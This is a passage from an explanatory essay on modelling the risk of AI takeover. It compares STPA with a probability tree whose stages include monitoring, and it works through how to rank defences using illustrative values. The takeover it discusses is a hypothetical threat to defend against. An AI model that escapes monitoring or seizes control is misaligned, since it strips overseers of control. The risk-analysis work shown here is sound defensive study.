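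STPA has its own gaps, though. Barrett and colleagues study a simple control system in normal operation. They say they haven't fully addressed groups of AI agents or self-improving systems, and they leave open whether the method could work for a superintelligence. Their worked example, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, is very different from a takeover. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, so it can give a defender a list of many ways to lose control without showing which to fix first.

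A tree can help with that choice even when its total is unreliable. Jackson and colleagues note that two models could disagree widely about expected damage and still rank the same defences in the same order, which they consider a good sign. Numbers also expose assumptions that words can hide. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than one containing a figure. Two people might both call E "a significant obstacle" and discover that they disagree only when one writes down 0.3 and the other 0.9.

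Analysts could also combine the two methods by using STPA to find ways monitoring might fail, then adding those to the tree under E. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) favour a different combination, with firm guarantees against unacceptable outcomes and probabilities for everything else. Takeover is surely unacceptable, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable AI can't achieve it.

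Some defences can be ranked without knowing any of the seven leaf values. If the leaves are independent, halving the probability of E halves the chance of takeover. This is at least as large a reduction as halving the probability of any single route under C or R, which can at most halve the probability of that route's stage.

With the invented values, halving c2 helps slightly more than halving r1, but halving r1 would help more if its true value were 0.4 instead of 0.2. An error of that size is quite likely, so a defender shouldn't use this tree to choose between the two routes.
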